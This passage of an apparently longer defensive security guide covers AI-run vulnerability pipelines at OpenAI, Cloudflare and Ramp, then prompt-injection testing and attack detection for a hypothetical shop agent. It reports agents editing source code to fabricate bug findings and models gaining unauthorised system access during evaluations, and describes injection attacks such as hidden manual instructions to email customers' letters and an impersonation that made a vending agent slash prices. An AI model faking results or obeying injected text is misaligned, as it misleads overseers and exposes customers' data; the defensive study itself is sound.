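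People write the severity scale and approve new entries in the issue tracker. OpenAI's first severity labels were too broad and varied with the agents' instructions. In response, staff kept numbered versions of the scale and the instructions, recorded the priority that human reviewers would have given and why, and checked samples by hand.

Defenders also have to identify duplicate reports. The shop might receive three reports about its letters, from a scanner, a customer who mistyped an address and an agent that noticed the missing check in the code, and one correction would close all three. OpenAI stopped sending issues to teams until its agents were better at spotting duplicates, and they eventually identified 37% of findings as duplicates. Comparing every report with every other soon takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 reports make 499,500 pairs. Cloudflare uses ordinary code to shortlist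 likely matches, for example by shared files and functions, and an agent then judges whether one fix would close several of them.

OpenAI's bottleneck was getting the application to start. The agents needed reproducible environments, so that software could rebuild the same code, libraries, database and settings on demand. The environments also had to be isolated, to keep a working exploit away from real customers, and disposable, so that each attempt started clean.

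A faulty test copy of the shop can give misleading results. If its login service doesn't work, the agent requests the other customer's letter, gets an error page and records that the server refused, although the flaw is real. If an earlier attempt left an administrator logged in, the next agent can open every letter even after an engineer has added the missing check. OpenAI had to work through missing components and differences in settings before it could tell a finding that did not reproduce from a test that had never run properly. It therefore began with selected services that it could run repeatedly. Agents reproduced 19.5% of findings at runtime, and the false-positive rate after this step was 0.81%.

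Cloudflare met the same obstacle. Its agents can record what they lack on a "wishlist", and they did so 25,472 times across 128 repositories. In one entry, an agent asked for a virtual machine running the FreeBSD operating system so that it could confirm an attack from start to finish.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reports that in mid-October, OpenAI's agents examined 2,308 candidate flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, and reproduced 1,724 (75%) within 30 hours. Engineers can build the kernel and start it in a virtual machine without the dozen other services that a company's internal application needs. This probably explains part of the gap between 75% and 19.5%, though OpenAI also used a newer model and a different mix of candidates.

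An agent that can run the software it is testing may still produce false evidence. Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code to make their exploit work, then reported the bug they had created. Cloudflare now requires a test that demonstrates the flaw in the unmodified code, and treats a finding without one as fake. The agent must also state who the attacker is and which protection the attack bypasses. A separate agent then tries to disprove the finding. This second agent cannot file findings of its own, so it gains nothing by letting a weak one through.

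### Ownership

Once a flaw is confirmed, the agents combine the evidence with ownership records, the issue tracker and staff messages to create a repair issue assigned to a named owner. People handle ambiguous cases such as the shop's letters, where the web team may own the page, a contractor may have written the upload code and customer service may own the agent.

Early in OpenAI's sprint, staff had to find the right team for each flaw themselves. After they made the ownership records usable by agents, the share of assignments that OpenAI counted as accepted rose to 90.6%. At that rate, about 12 of every 123 confirmed flaws would still need a person to find the right team. OpenAI also notes that a correctly assigned issue can still go unread.

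SC Media's *AI 'solved' the wrong half of the vulnerability management lifecycle*, an opinion column by a veteran of offensive security, places the real delay at this point and just before it. A developer who receives a report asks whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the company's own setup. If nobody knows, the developer puts it behind work already promised for the quarter, which the columnist considers the right decision given the information available. Including the two test customers and the saved response in the issue about the letters gives the developer that information from the start.

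The columnist goes further, saying remediation was never a problem of patching capacity. Cloudflare's experience only partly supports this, because automating the earlier stages moved the company's bottleneck to reviewing fixes and getting them into the product.

### Verified remediation

An agent uses the assigned issue, the evidence and the repository's instructions to write a patch. It checks that the attack no longer works and that the application still works normally. An engineer reviews the patch and merges it into the main copy of the code. Somebody then deploys that code to the running servers, and the flaw is closed only when a retest there fails to reproduce it.

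Many trackers close an issue when its fix is merged, so it is easy to overlook whether the fix has been deployed. Suppose the shop has four servers. An engineer merges the letter fix on Monday and deploys it on Tuesday, while one server is down for maintenance. That server returns on Wednesday with the old code. If the shop spreads requests at random, a quarter of them can again fetch other people's letters, and a retest with a single request has a 75% chance of reaching a corrected server and passing. Retesting with ten requests cuts the chance of missing the old server to about 6%. The developers' test copy, which holds real customer letters, needs its own retest.

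OpenAI found this gap in its own systems when follow-up checks showed that some merged patches had not reached the whole fleet. After a small trial, it expanded the checks and had them post a comment on each confirmed fix. It did not let the software reopen issues automatically, because a fix still waiting for deployment looks the same as one that failed. The published workflow proposes a retest after deployment, but each company has to build that integration itself.

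Atlassian, which makes workplace software, runs a program that checks whether a fix is live before updating the ticket. The repair agent at Shopify, an online-shop platform, keeps a list of its work but starts each run by comparing that list with the live code and the vulnerability tracker.

Agents' patches also need checking because they can leave the flaw open or cause new problems. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested models on difficult new flaws, giving them background information of mixed accuracy. On average, only 26% of their patches fixed the flaw without creating a security problem or wrongly changing the application. Gatti, who tested agents on known vulnerabilities, describes a patch that changed the right file and passed every regression test but left the same flaw open in another branch of the logic.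 In the shop, the agent might add the check to the page that displays a letter but leave the printable version open to anyone.

OpenAI wrote all its patches with Codex and reports that it rolled back only 0.53% of fixes. This may be consistent with 1Password's result, since the sprint's patches went through tests and human review before deployment. But the rollback rate excludes small faults that people repair with a second patch. It also excludes faults that nobody notices, as can happen when a patch leaves the printable letters exposed but breaks nothing. The security firm Trail of Bits looked for such faults directly when it reviewed its work with OpenAI on open-source projects. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that the firm found 21 regressions in more than 130 merged changes, or up to 16%, though none broke a security protection.

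Fixes stall for longer outside a company's own code, because the finder cannot merge them. On 25 October, the same project's public dashboard listed 1,995 findings. Its contributors had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 466. Maintainers also have to read bad patches. Google says many open-source developers have received large volumes of AI-written patches that took more effort to sort and review than they were worth.

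### What OpenAI's rates leave open

OpenAI publishes percentages from the sprint without the counts behind them, and it does not state what the 19.5% of findings it reproduced is a percentage of. Suppose 1,000 findings arrive and OpenAI removes 37% as duplicates, leaving 630. If it reproduced 19.5% of those 630, it confirmed 123 flaws. If the 19.5% refers to all 1,000 findings, it confirmed 195, nearly a third of the distinct ones. The 19.5% might also refer only to the findings that agents managed to test, in which case OpenAI confirmed fewer than 123.

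| Of 1,000 findings | If the base is the 630 distinct findings | If the base is all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings | 630 | 630 |
| Reproduced at runtime | 123 | 195 |
| False alarms among those, at 0.81% | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Distinct findings not reproduced | 507 | 435 |

The last row matters most to a defender because some of its 435 to 507 findings may be real flaws in services that would not start. Others are false, and OpenAI does not publish the split. The 0.81% covers only findings that passed validation, so it does not measure how many real flaws the process set aside. If one in ten of the 507 were real, OpenAI would have left about 50 real flaws unconfirmed while avoiding nearly every false alarm.

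The smallest counts that match the published rates are one rollback in 187 fixes (0.53%) and one false finding among 123 validated findings (0.81%). If the true counts are near these minimums, each rate rests on a single event and could easily have been several times higher. OpenAI also does not give the length of the sprint or the period over which it counted rollbacks.

OpenAI reported all these figures itself, and it sells the tools. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* described Defense Factory as one of two linked OpenAI offerings, available as a preview plug-in for ChatGPT. The account of the sprint therefore also serves as advertising. OpenAI did include unflattering details, such as the undeployed patches, and Brockman tells readers that competitors' tools are worth evaluating too. The percentages help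 show where work got stuck, but they aren't suitable targets for other companies.

### Cloudflare and Ramp

Cloudflare reported that its harness had produced 20,799 candidate flaws by June 2026, of which about 12,057 (58%) passed validation. Findings from another internal harness brought the total to 13,841. Agents removed 5,442 duplicates, and another 1,154 belonged to the wrong repository or posed little risk, which left 7,245 for engineering teams.

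Duplicates made up 39% of Cloudflare's pool, close to OpenAI's 37%. Since the two companies used different tools, a team that starts scanning at this scale might expect more than a third of its findings to be repeats. The 58% that survived validation is not comparable with OpenAI's 19.5%, because Cloudflare's agents must build a case for a finding before they file it, while OpenAI's pool also included old reports from other tools.

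Cloudflare does not give a rate for the flaws it misses, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real codebase, but repeated runs keep finding new ones. It also does not say how many of the 7,245 findings its teams have fixed. Like OpenAI, Cloudflare has a commercial interest, since it offers customers a product based on the same approach.

Its worked example is a single repository with about 30,000 lines of code. Agents produce 100 findings in three to four hours and take another three hours to reduce them to 80 distinct bugs. At five minutes each, the 80 patches take six hours and 40 minutes, so the whole run takes about 14 hours. An engineer then has to review every patch, and releasing 80 changes at once could break the product. The fixes for the ten or so most serious bugs reach production in five days, and the rest take 15 to 20 days.

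Ramp's smaller pipeline found, validated and fixed about 100 security issues in six days. After its detectors finish, another agent looks for false positives. This check reduced false positives by about 40% in Ramp's test sample. If 50 of 100 reports were false, a 40% reduction would leave 30 false reports among the 80 left, so the pipeline still needs proof that each remaining report is real.

Ramp's engineers found it hard to reproduce complicated flaws against a live deployment, so a validator agent instead writes an integration test, a short program that runs several parts of the code together. For the letter flaw, the test would act as one customer, request another customer's letter, and pass only if the server refused. The test fails at first, which confirms the flaw. The fixing agent then changes the code until the test passes, and the test stays in place to catch the flaw if it returns.

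This is probably the better starting point for the shop, because most codebases already have tests that an agent can copy. But it checks only what the tests cover. If the shop also keeps the letters in a cloud folder that anyone on the internet can open, the test will pass even though the letters are exposed. Finding that mistake requires checking the running system and its settings.

Ramp's headline says it fixed the issues with "0 humans", but OpenAI's playbook says in its summary of the same case that people reviewed the proposed changes before merging. Both can be true if the headline refers only to finding the flaws and writing the fixes. Cloudflare also bars agents from merging code, partly because its rules on changes require a person's recorded approval.

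### Moving engineers at Anthropic

Reviewing patches, rebuilding environments and replacing old systems all take engineers' time. OpenAI's playbook tells executives to pause lower-priority projects to free up that time, and Anthropic did this on a larger scale than most companies could. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide push that began in early April. The company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from model training to security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

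Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was a likely target for well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using far more autonomous agents than its access controls were built for.

Much of the work limited what an intruder could do with a flaw that nobody had found yet. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and made internal services verify each other's identity. These measures would not stop someone from exploiting the shop's letter flaw, because the server sends the letters in reply to an ordinary web request. But they would make it much harder for an intruder running code on that server to send out the rest of the data or move to another machine.

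Anthropic does not publish the exit criteria or the number of flaws its engineers fixed, so outsiders cannot compare the results of the push with those of OpenAI's sprint. Anthropic does say that the push missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such evaluations. Somebody had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside evaluator's environment, where Anthropic's engineers had no code to patch.

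## How do defenders test weaknesses that lie in the model's behaviour?

An engineer can remove the flaw in the shop's letter page by adding the missing access check. She can't fix the problem of a supplier hiding an instruction in a product manual the same way, because the agent's model reads the manual and the shop's own instructions as one stream of text. She can make the model less likely to follow hidden instructions and limit the harm when it does. After either change, she has to measure how often attacks still work.

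OWASP has ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications since its first such list in 2023. According to *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, it is becoming more common to doubt, as David C does, that anyone will ever eliminate it.

### Lowering the odds and limiting the damage

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for him. The shop's agent can read customers' letters and send email, and the supplier needs it to do both for him because he can't do either himself.

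Developers can make an attack less likely to work by including attacks in the model's training and rewarding it for ignoring them and finishing its task. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post about an attacking model of that name, describes "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the attacker's text imitates the notes a model writes to itself while reasoning. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model that OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red.

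A low success rate for familiar attacks can be misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's open Llama model trained to resist injection. SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for testing agents. Nasr and colleagues used software that rewrote its attacks based on the model's responses, and it found a working attack in 96% of scenarios.

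A filter is a separate model that reads the manual first and blocks suspicious text. The same software beat three commercial and open filters in about 90% or more of scenarios, and a fourth in 71%, when each protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Filters also interfere with ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a filter, but only 39% with either of two of the filters. In the shop, an overcautious filter might reject a genuine manual because it tells the reader to unplug the lamp. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

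Limits on the agent's tools work differently, because ordinary code enforces them whatever the model outputs. Suppose the shop changes the email tool so that it accepts only the address of the customer in the conversation. The model may follow the supplier's instruction as often as before, but the tool will not send him the letters.

With that limit alone, a dishonest customer could still persuade the agent to find somebody else's letter and email it to her own address, which the tool allows. So the document search also has to return only the current customer's letters. Even with both limits, a supplier's hidden text could make the agent give customers a false address for returns. Only retraining, a filter or a check on the agent's answers would make that less likely.

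David C passes on a rule from a discussion between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier has no right to read letters, so the agent should lose access to them once it has opened a supplier's manual. The shop could still have ordinary code send return labels when the customer presses a button.

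Some designs go further and have the agent choose its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues didn't test these designs because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios, and they add that the designs suit a limited range of tasks. The shop's agent could plan ahead to look up the returns policy and send a label, but it couldn't handle a complaint whose next step depends on what the customer's letter says.

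### A test suite for the shop's agent

A behavioural test suite is a collection of attacks and ordinary tasks that software runs against an agent. Two public lists help engineers decide what to include. The OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications lists broad classes of risk, so the team can check that it hasn't missed one. ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, collects tactics, techniques and case studies of attacks on AI systems. Croft, in *AI Security Defense Guide*, compares it to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how ordinary hackers operate. ATLAS is more useful for working out an attack route, such as how a supplier might get from a shared folder to a customer's letters.

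Neither list describes the shop, so someone has to turn each entry into a test case that defines what counts as failure. The risk names in this table come from OWASP's 2025 edition.

| Test case | OWASP risk | What counts as a failure | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's manual hides an instruction to email letters elsewhere | Prompt injection | The agent tries to email anyone except the customer | Code |
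| A customer asks about another customer's letter | Sensitive information disclosure | An invented phrase planted in that letter appears in the answer | Code |
| A customer tries to obtain the agent's standing instructions | System prompt leakage | The answer gives away their substance | Model, with a person checking samples |
| After retraining, a customer asks for a refund without a receipt | Data and model poisoning | The agent promises the refund | Model, with a person checking samples |
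| A customer asks how to return a lamp | None | The agent gives a wrong answer or sends no label | Code and model |

The last row is there because an agent that refuses every request would pass the other four. The tests run on a copy of the shop with invented letters and an email tool that records messages without sending them.

The suite should run again whenever the model, the prompt or a tool changes. That would have meant at least four runs for the shop between February and May. The last change, the supplier folder, also required a new test case, because a suite from January would not include an attack through a supplier's file. A company that rents its model should also run the suite on a schedule, in case the developer changes the model without notice.

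Free tools can do part of this work. NVIDIA's garak is a scanner with ready-made probes for jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage and other failures, and detectors that check the answers. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit that helps engineers build attacks, including ones that span several messages, convert them into other forms and score the results. For the shop, garak is quicker for comparing two models before choosing one, and PyRIT is better suited to attacking the finished agent. Neither tool contains the shop's rule about email addresses, so the shop's engineers have to write that check themselves.

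### How many runs are enough

Suppose the supplier's hidden instruction works 5% of the time. It fails on any one attempt with probability 0.95, so it fails 60 times in a row with probability 0.95^60, or about 5%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

Customers can trigger those 60 attempts for the supplier. The attack runs again each time a customer's question leads the agent to open the manual, so 60 customers asking about the same lamp would be enough.

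Data from real attackers show the same effect. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 language-model challenges. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, yet people eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. They averaged about 32 attempts per challenge. If each attempt had an independent 1.97% chance of success, at least one of 32 would succeed about 47% of the time. The close match is partly luck, because some people made thousands of attempts and others only a few.

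A test without a single success is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the shop runs an attack 300 times and it never works. The highest true success rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05,

which is p ≈ 1%. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of tests.) If the true rate were 1%, an attacker with 300 tries would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. So 300 clean tests can't rule out an attack that would almost certainly work for somebody who tried as often as the testers did. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests don't establish that.

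Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. If each run costs two cents, that is $60 for one attack and $12,000 for a suite of 200. The shop could reserve the 3,000-run tests for attacks that would expose letters and use fewer runs for the rest.

The pass threshold should depend on what is supposed to stop the attack. If code restricts the email tool, a single message to a stranger means the code is broken, and the team should block the release. If only the model's training prevents the attack, a threshold of zero isn't realistic, so the team has to compare the new version with the old one. Small samples make this comparison difficult. Suppose an attack works in 6 of 300 runs before a prompt change and 12 of 300 afterwards. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. With 1,200 runs of each version and the same rates, that would happen less than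 one time in 200.

Repeating one attack 300 times also doesn't test other ways to word it. *AutoPI* therefore makes coverage, or how much the successful attacks differ, a goal alongside the success rate. The shop might first run many different attacks a few times each, then repeat any that worked at least once.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a large public record of such attempts. It reports on a competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, and attacks succeeded even against Opus 4.5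 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, so real attackers would probably find hijacking harder.

When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. For the more robust models, the rerun success rate was 50% or somewhat more. OpenAI's bounty also requires a 50% reproduction rate for reports. A team that drops an attack from its suite after one failed rerun would discard many that still work.

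Attacks that work against strong models are the most useful to collect. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while none of the sampled attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5.

### When the grader is wrong

People cannot read thousands of transcripts, so software has to decide which attacks succeeded. Code can reliably check whether the agent called the email tool with the wrong address. Deciding whether an answer reveals the substance of the system prompt takes judgement, and teams usually use a second model for this.

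Dziemian and colleagues used both methods. Code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack from the user. An attack had to score above 7 on each criterion to succeed. The organisers took that threshold from earlier competitions and did not tune it on their own data. A different threshold would have changed the success rates.

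Grading errors matter most when successes are rare. Suppose an attack works once in 1,000 runs, and the grader catches 80% of successes but wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs, it will flag about eight real successes and 100 false ones. Missed successes also make a clean result weaker evidence of safety. Even if this grader raised no false alarms, 300 runs without a flagged success would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 1.2%. The team should therefore check a sample of the unflagged runs by hand as well as the flagged ones.

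Attackers can also target the grader. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model to make another model produce a particular phrase, and the attacking model learned that repeating a string many times raised its score. This exploited language models' known tendency to echo repeated text and showed little about the defence. Automatic evaluation also sometimes failed in their contest with human attackers, and human judges had to decide appeals.

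### Attackers who adjust to the defence

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack to get past it. Most defences that Nasr and colleagues examined had reported attack success rates near zero, because their developers had tested them on fixed lists of old attacks or with weak automated ones. Adaptive attacks defeated 12 defences, most of them in more than 90% of cases. One technique marks off text in the prompt so that the model can distinguish trusted from untrusted material. Ready-made attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

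*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes a simple loop that automated attackers share. One model writes an attack, the target responds, a grader scores the response, and the first model uses the score to revise the attack. Nasr and colleagues' version allowed up to 800 queries per scenario. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without any defence, half of its successful attacks took 13 queries or fewer.

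The shop needs both a fixed list of attacks, which will show when an old weakness has returned, and an attacking model, which can write new attacks against each new version. The team should keep some of those new attacks out of any retraining, or later tests will measure how well the model has memorised them.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model alongside a group of defending models on a very large scale. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and completing their tasks. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers added defenders with different weaknesses. They also left whole classes of attack out of GPT-5.6's training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these classes, well below its results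 on some familiar ones.

### People against automated attackers

Two studies from 2025 appear to disagree about whether people or software find more attacks. Mulla and colleagues found that automated approaches solved 69.5% of challenges, while manual approaches solved 47.6%. Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with their search software on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The contestants collectively broke all 29, while the software broke 69%.

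Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the security company that runs the challenge site. Participants chose whether to use software or work by hand, and people are more likely to write a script when a challenge is hard. The researchers also identified automated sessions partly by their number of attempts, which averaged 472.5, against 8.0 for manual sessions. Much of the advantage of automation may therefore come from persistence, but it is still a real advantage because software can easily make many attempts.

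Nasr and colleagues gave the human testers a different advantage. A scenario counted as a human success if any participant broke it, and usually several hundred tried, while the search software had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the software, and the other two broke fewer than it did. The group as a whole beat the software, but that doesn't show that a typical tester would.

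By July 2026, OpenAI reported that the attack software GPT-Red had succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when OpenAI asked it for a single attack without letting it practise on the target.

The conditions were not equal, however, because the human contestants had spread their effort over 13 models with hidden names, and the organisers added GPT-5.1 only partway through. Wallace and colleagues describe the measure as an average success rate, so the 13% is probably not comparable with the 100% in the earlier study, where one success by anyone was enough. OpenAI also ran the test on its own product. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss, and a 2025 result from a simpler search program is no longer a good guide to what automated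 attackers can do.

Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) gives examples from jailbreaking. People often miss strange-looking inputs that software finds when it has access to a model's internals. But people discovered that some models answer a harmful question if it is in the past tense, which automated methods had not found on their own. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), instructions for human testers tend to draw on expertise in a particular field, while those for agents tend to target harm in general. This may explain some of the difference in what they find.

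In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts spent 144 hours attacking agents, for about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model. That is about 20 attempts an hour and $52 for each success. At the same hourly rate, the shop could hire one expert for two days for about $2,200, then use software to generate variations on whatever the expert found. Mulla and colleagues recommend this division of labour, although people in their data who mixed the two approaches did worse (63.1%) than those who only used automation (76.9%). Some of those who mixed them may have turned to software after failing by hand.

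### Testing the model or the whole system

Majumdar and colleagues argue that testers focus too much on the model. They distinguish micro-level red teaming, which attacks the model, from macro-level red teaming, which examines the whole system and the decisions behind it. In their view, many failures arise from interactions between components, users and surroundings, and so do not occur when the model is tested alone in a laboratory.

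A test of the shop's downloaded model would not cover the problems with the supplier folder, the email key that can reach any address or the conversations that go into the next round of training. Testing the model alone can also make a system look worse than it is, because a successful injection does little harm if the email tool blocks the resulting action. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the attack success rates in their tests are higher than real attackers would achieve, because the tests leave out protections around the model.

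In an OpenAI test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent from Andon Labs that set prices and ordered stock for a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. It got the price cut by pretending to be a trusted administrator. Retraining might teach the model to doubt such claims, while code that checks the sender's identity before any price change would stop the attack however it was worded.

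Model-level testing is useful because one weakness in a model can affect thousands of applications. In the competition, a family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If companies tested only their own systems, each would have to find this weakness separately, whereas a developer that finds it in the model can reduce it for all its customers. Developers can also repeat such tests cheaply and compare one version with the next. When OpenAI reran human attacks from the competition on GPT-5.6, none worked according to the final grades, in which a person had corrected one error.

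Those attacks were old, though, and when GPT-Red wrote new ones for the same scenarios, just under 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded. At that rate, an attacker needs about 75 independent tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. Dziemian and colleagues conclude from the shared weaknesses that developers cannot rely on training alone and should also limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from the decisions that control them.

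Majumdar and colleagues see tests of the model and tests of the whole system as complementary. They concede that methods from conventional security may not transfer well to systems whose behaviour varies from run to run, and they say that tools for tracing failures across a whole system still need developing. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where to spend effort, which depends on who is testing. A developer has the data and computing power to improve the model for everyone. The shop can do more with its own time by attacking a full copy of its agent, including the supplier folder, and asking the model's developer for its test results.

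## How do defenders detect and contain an attack on a running AI system?

However well a team tests an agent, an attack will eventually succeed, and defenders then have to notice it, stop it and find out what it did. All three depend on records the system was already keeping when the attack began.

### What to log

An ordinary web server log for the online shop shows that a customer sent a chat message at 14:02 and got a reply. It doesn't show that the agent opened a supplier's manual while writing the reply, or that the manual contained an instruction to email somebody's letters to a stranger. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists the extra records that investigators need. The main ones for the shop's agent would be these.

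| Record | In the shop | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The customer's message | Direct prompt injection, jailbreaks |
| Retrieved text | The manuals and letters the agent opened | Hidden instructions, access to another customer's letter |
| Output | The agent's answer, word for word | Leaked letters, leaked system prompt, harmful advice |
| Tool calls | Each search and email, with its address, attachments and any refusal | Attempts to send data out or misuse a tool |
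| Identity | The customer's account and the credential the agent used | Repeated attempts from one account, use of a stolen key |
| Model version | The exact model file and system prompt | An unauthorised change of model |
| Length and response time | The amount of text in each exchange and the delay | Model extraction, attempts to overload the service |
| Time and session number | One number on every record from the same conversation | The order of events across several systems |

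The log should include the retrieved text itself, because a supplier can replace the manual with a harmless file of the same name after the attack. It should also include the exact output, because the model's answers vary from run to run and asking again may not reproduce a lost reply.

Even a complete record of the agent's activity misses some attacks. A customer who changes the number in a letter's web address never sends anything to the model, so only the web server and the database record it. The team needs those logs too, and it should keep all the logs in a store that the agent's keys can't change.

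Storage is unlikely to be the main problem with logging prompts. At 20 kilobytes for each prompt and its surrounding records, a million prompts take up 20 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Privacy is a harder problem, because a customer who asks about returning a shower seat may mention her hip operation, and the log then contains health information she never meant to give the security team. A log of a year's conversations would also be valuable to steal.

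CoSAI advises teams to put privacy controls on prompt logs and to decide during system design how long to keep data. The shop could remove card numbers before saving anything, keep full conversations for 30 days with access limited to a few named people, and keep tool calls, account numbers and fingerprints of the retrieved files for a year. If the team discovered an attack on day 40, it would still know which accounts and files were involved, but it would no longer have the full conversations. As soon as an incident begins, someone has to stop the automatic deletion.

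Companies increasingly have a language model read the logs, but CoSAI's earlier paper on preparing defenders warns that such a model could itself leak sensitive data. The model also reads text that attackers wrote, so it has the same weakness as the shop's agent reading a supplier's manual. It should run in isolation, without any tool that can send messages out.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the retail group's agents receive 1,000,000 prompts in a week, of which 100 are attacks. A detector reads every prompt, catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless prompts.

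The detector catches 99 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, or about 1,000. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

If an analyst needs 15 minutes for each alert, the 1,099 alerts take about 275 hours, a full week's work for seven people. Analysts who find ten false alarms for every attack will probably start closing alerts after a glance and miss some of the attacks.

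The cause is the rarity of attacks. If *a* is the share of prompts that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless prompts it flags, the share of alerts that are real is

*da* / (*da* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

The same detector would look almost perfect in a supplier's demonstration where half the prompts were attacks, because 99.9% of its alerts would be real. If ten of the million prompts were attacks instead of 100, only 1% of its alerts would be real. A buyer should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic and multiply it by the number of prompts the company expects. For half of the retail group's alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless prompt in 10,000, a tenth of its present rate.

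### Combining signals

Defenders can more easily raise the share of alerts that are real by also checking what the agent does next. Suppose a separate alarm goes off when the agent makes an unusual tool call, such as sending an email to an address it has never used. This alarm is much less accurate than the text detector, catching 90% of attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts. But if the two make their mistakes independently, alerting only when both go off leaves about 89 real alerts (99 × 0.9) and 10 false ones (1,000 × 0.01).

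| Rule for raising an alert | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Unusual tool call | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Either one | almost 100 | 10,989 | 0.9% |
| Both together | 89 | 10 | 90% |

The joint rule misses 11 attacks instead of one. The group can recover some of that loss by calling a person only when both alarms go off and using a milder automatic response when only one does. For example, if only the text detector flags a message, the agent could lose its email tool for the rest of the conversation. A false alarm would then cause a customer some inconvenience without taking up the analysts' time.

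The 90% figure is optimistic because it assumes that the two detectors raise false alarms independently. A genuine manual might ask the reader to send a warranty form to the manufacturer. The text detector could flag that request as an instruction, and the request may also lead the agent to email a new address, which is an unusual tool call. If 20% of the text detector's false alarms also involved an unusual tool call, the joint rule would produce 200 false alerts, and only 31% of alerts would be real.

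Attackers also adapt. Nasr and colleagues beat most filters like the text detector in about 90% of scenarios, so the detector might catch ten of 100 determined attacks instead of 99. The joint rule would then catch nine. The tool-call alarm should be harder to evade, because a supplier who wants the letters has to get the email sent, however he words the instruction.

Restricting the email tool makes this alarm much more accurate. Once the tool accepts only the current customer's address, harmless conversations should almost never lead to a refused email. If one in 100,000 did, a million prompts would produce ten false alerts. Assuming 90 of the 100 attacks still led to a refusal, 90% of alerts would be real, without any text detector.

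Decoys work on the same principle. SANS, which trains security staff, recommends fake credentials and systems because automated attackers can't easily tell them from real ones. The shop could put a letter from an invented customer in the document store, along with an email key that opens nothing. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use that key, so even one attempt justifies calling someone.

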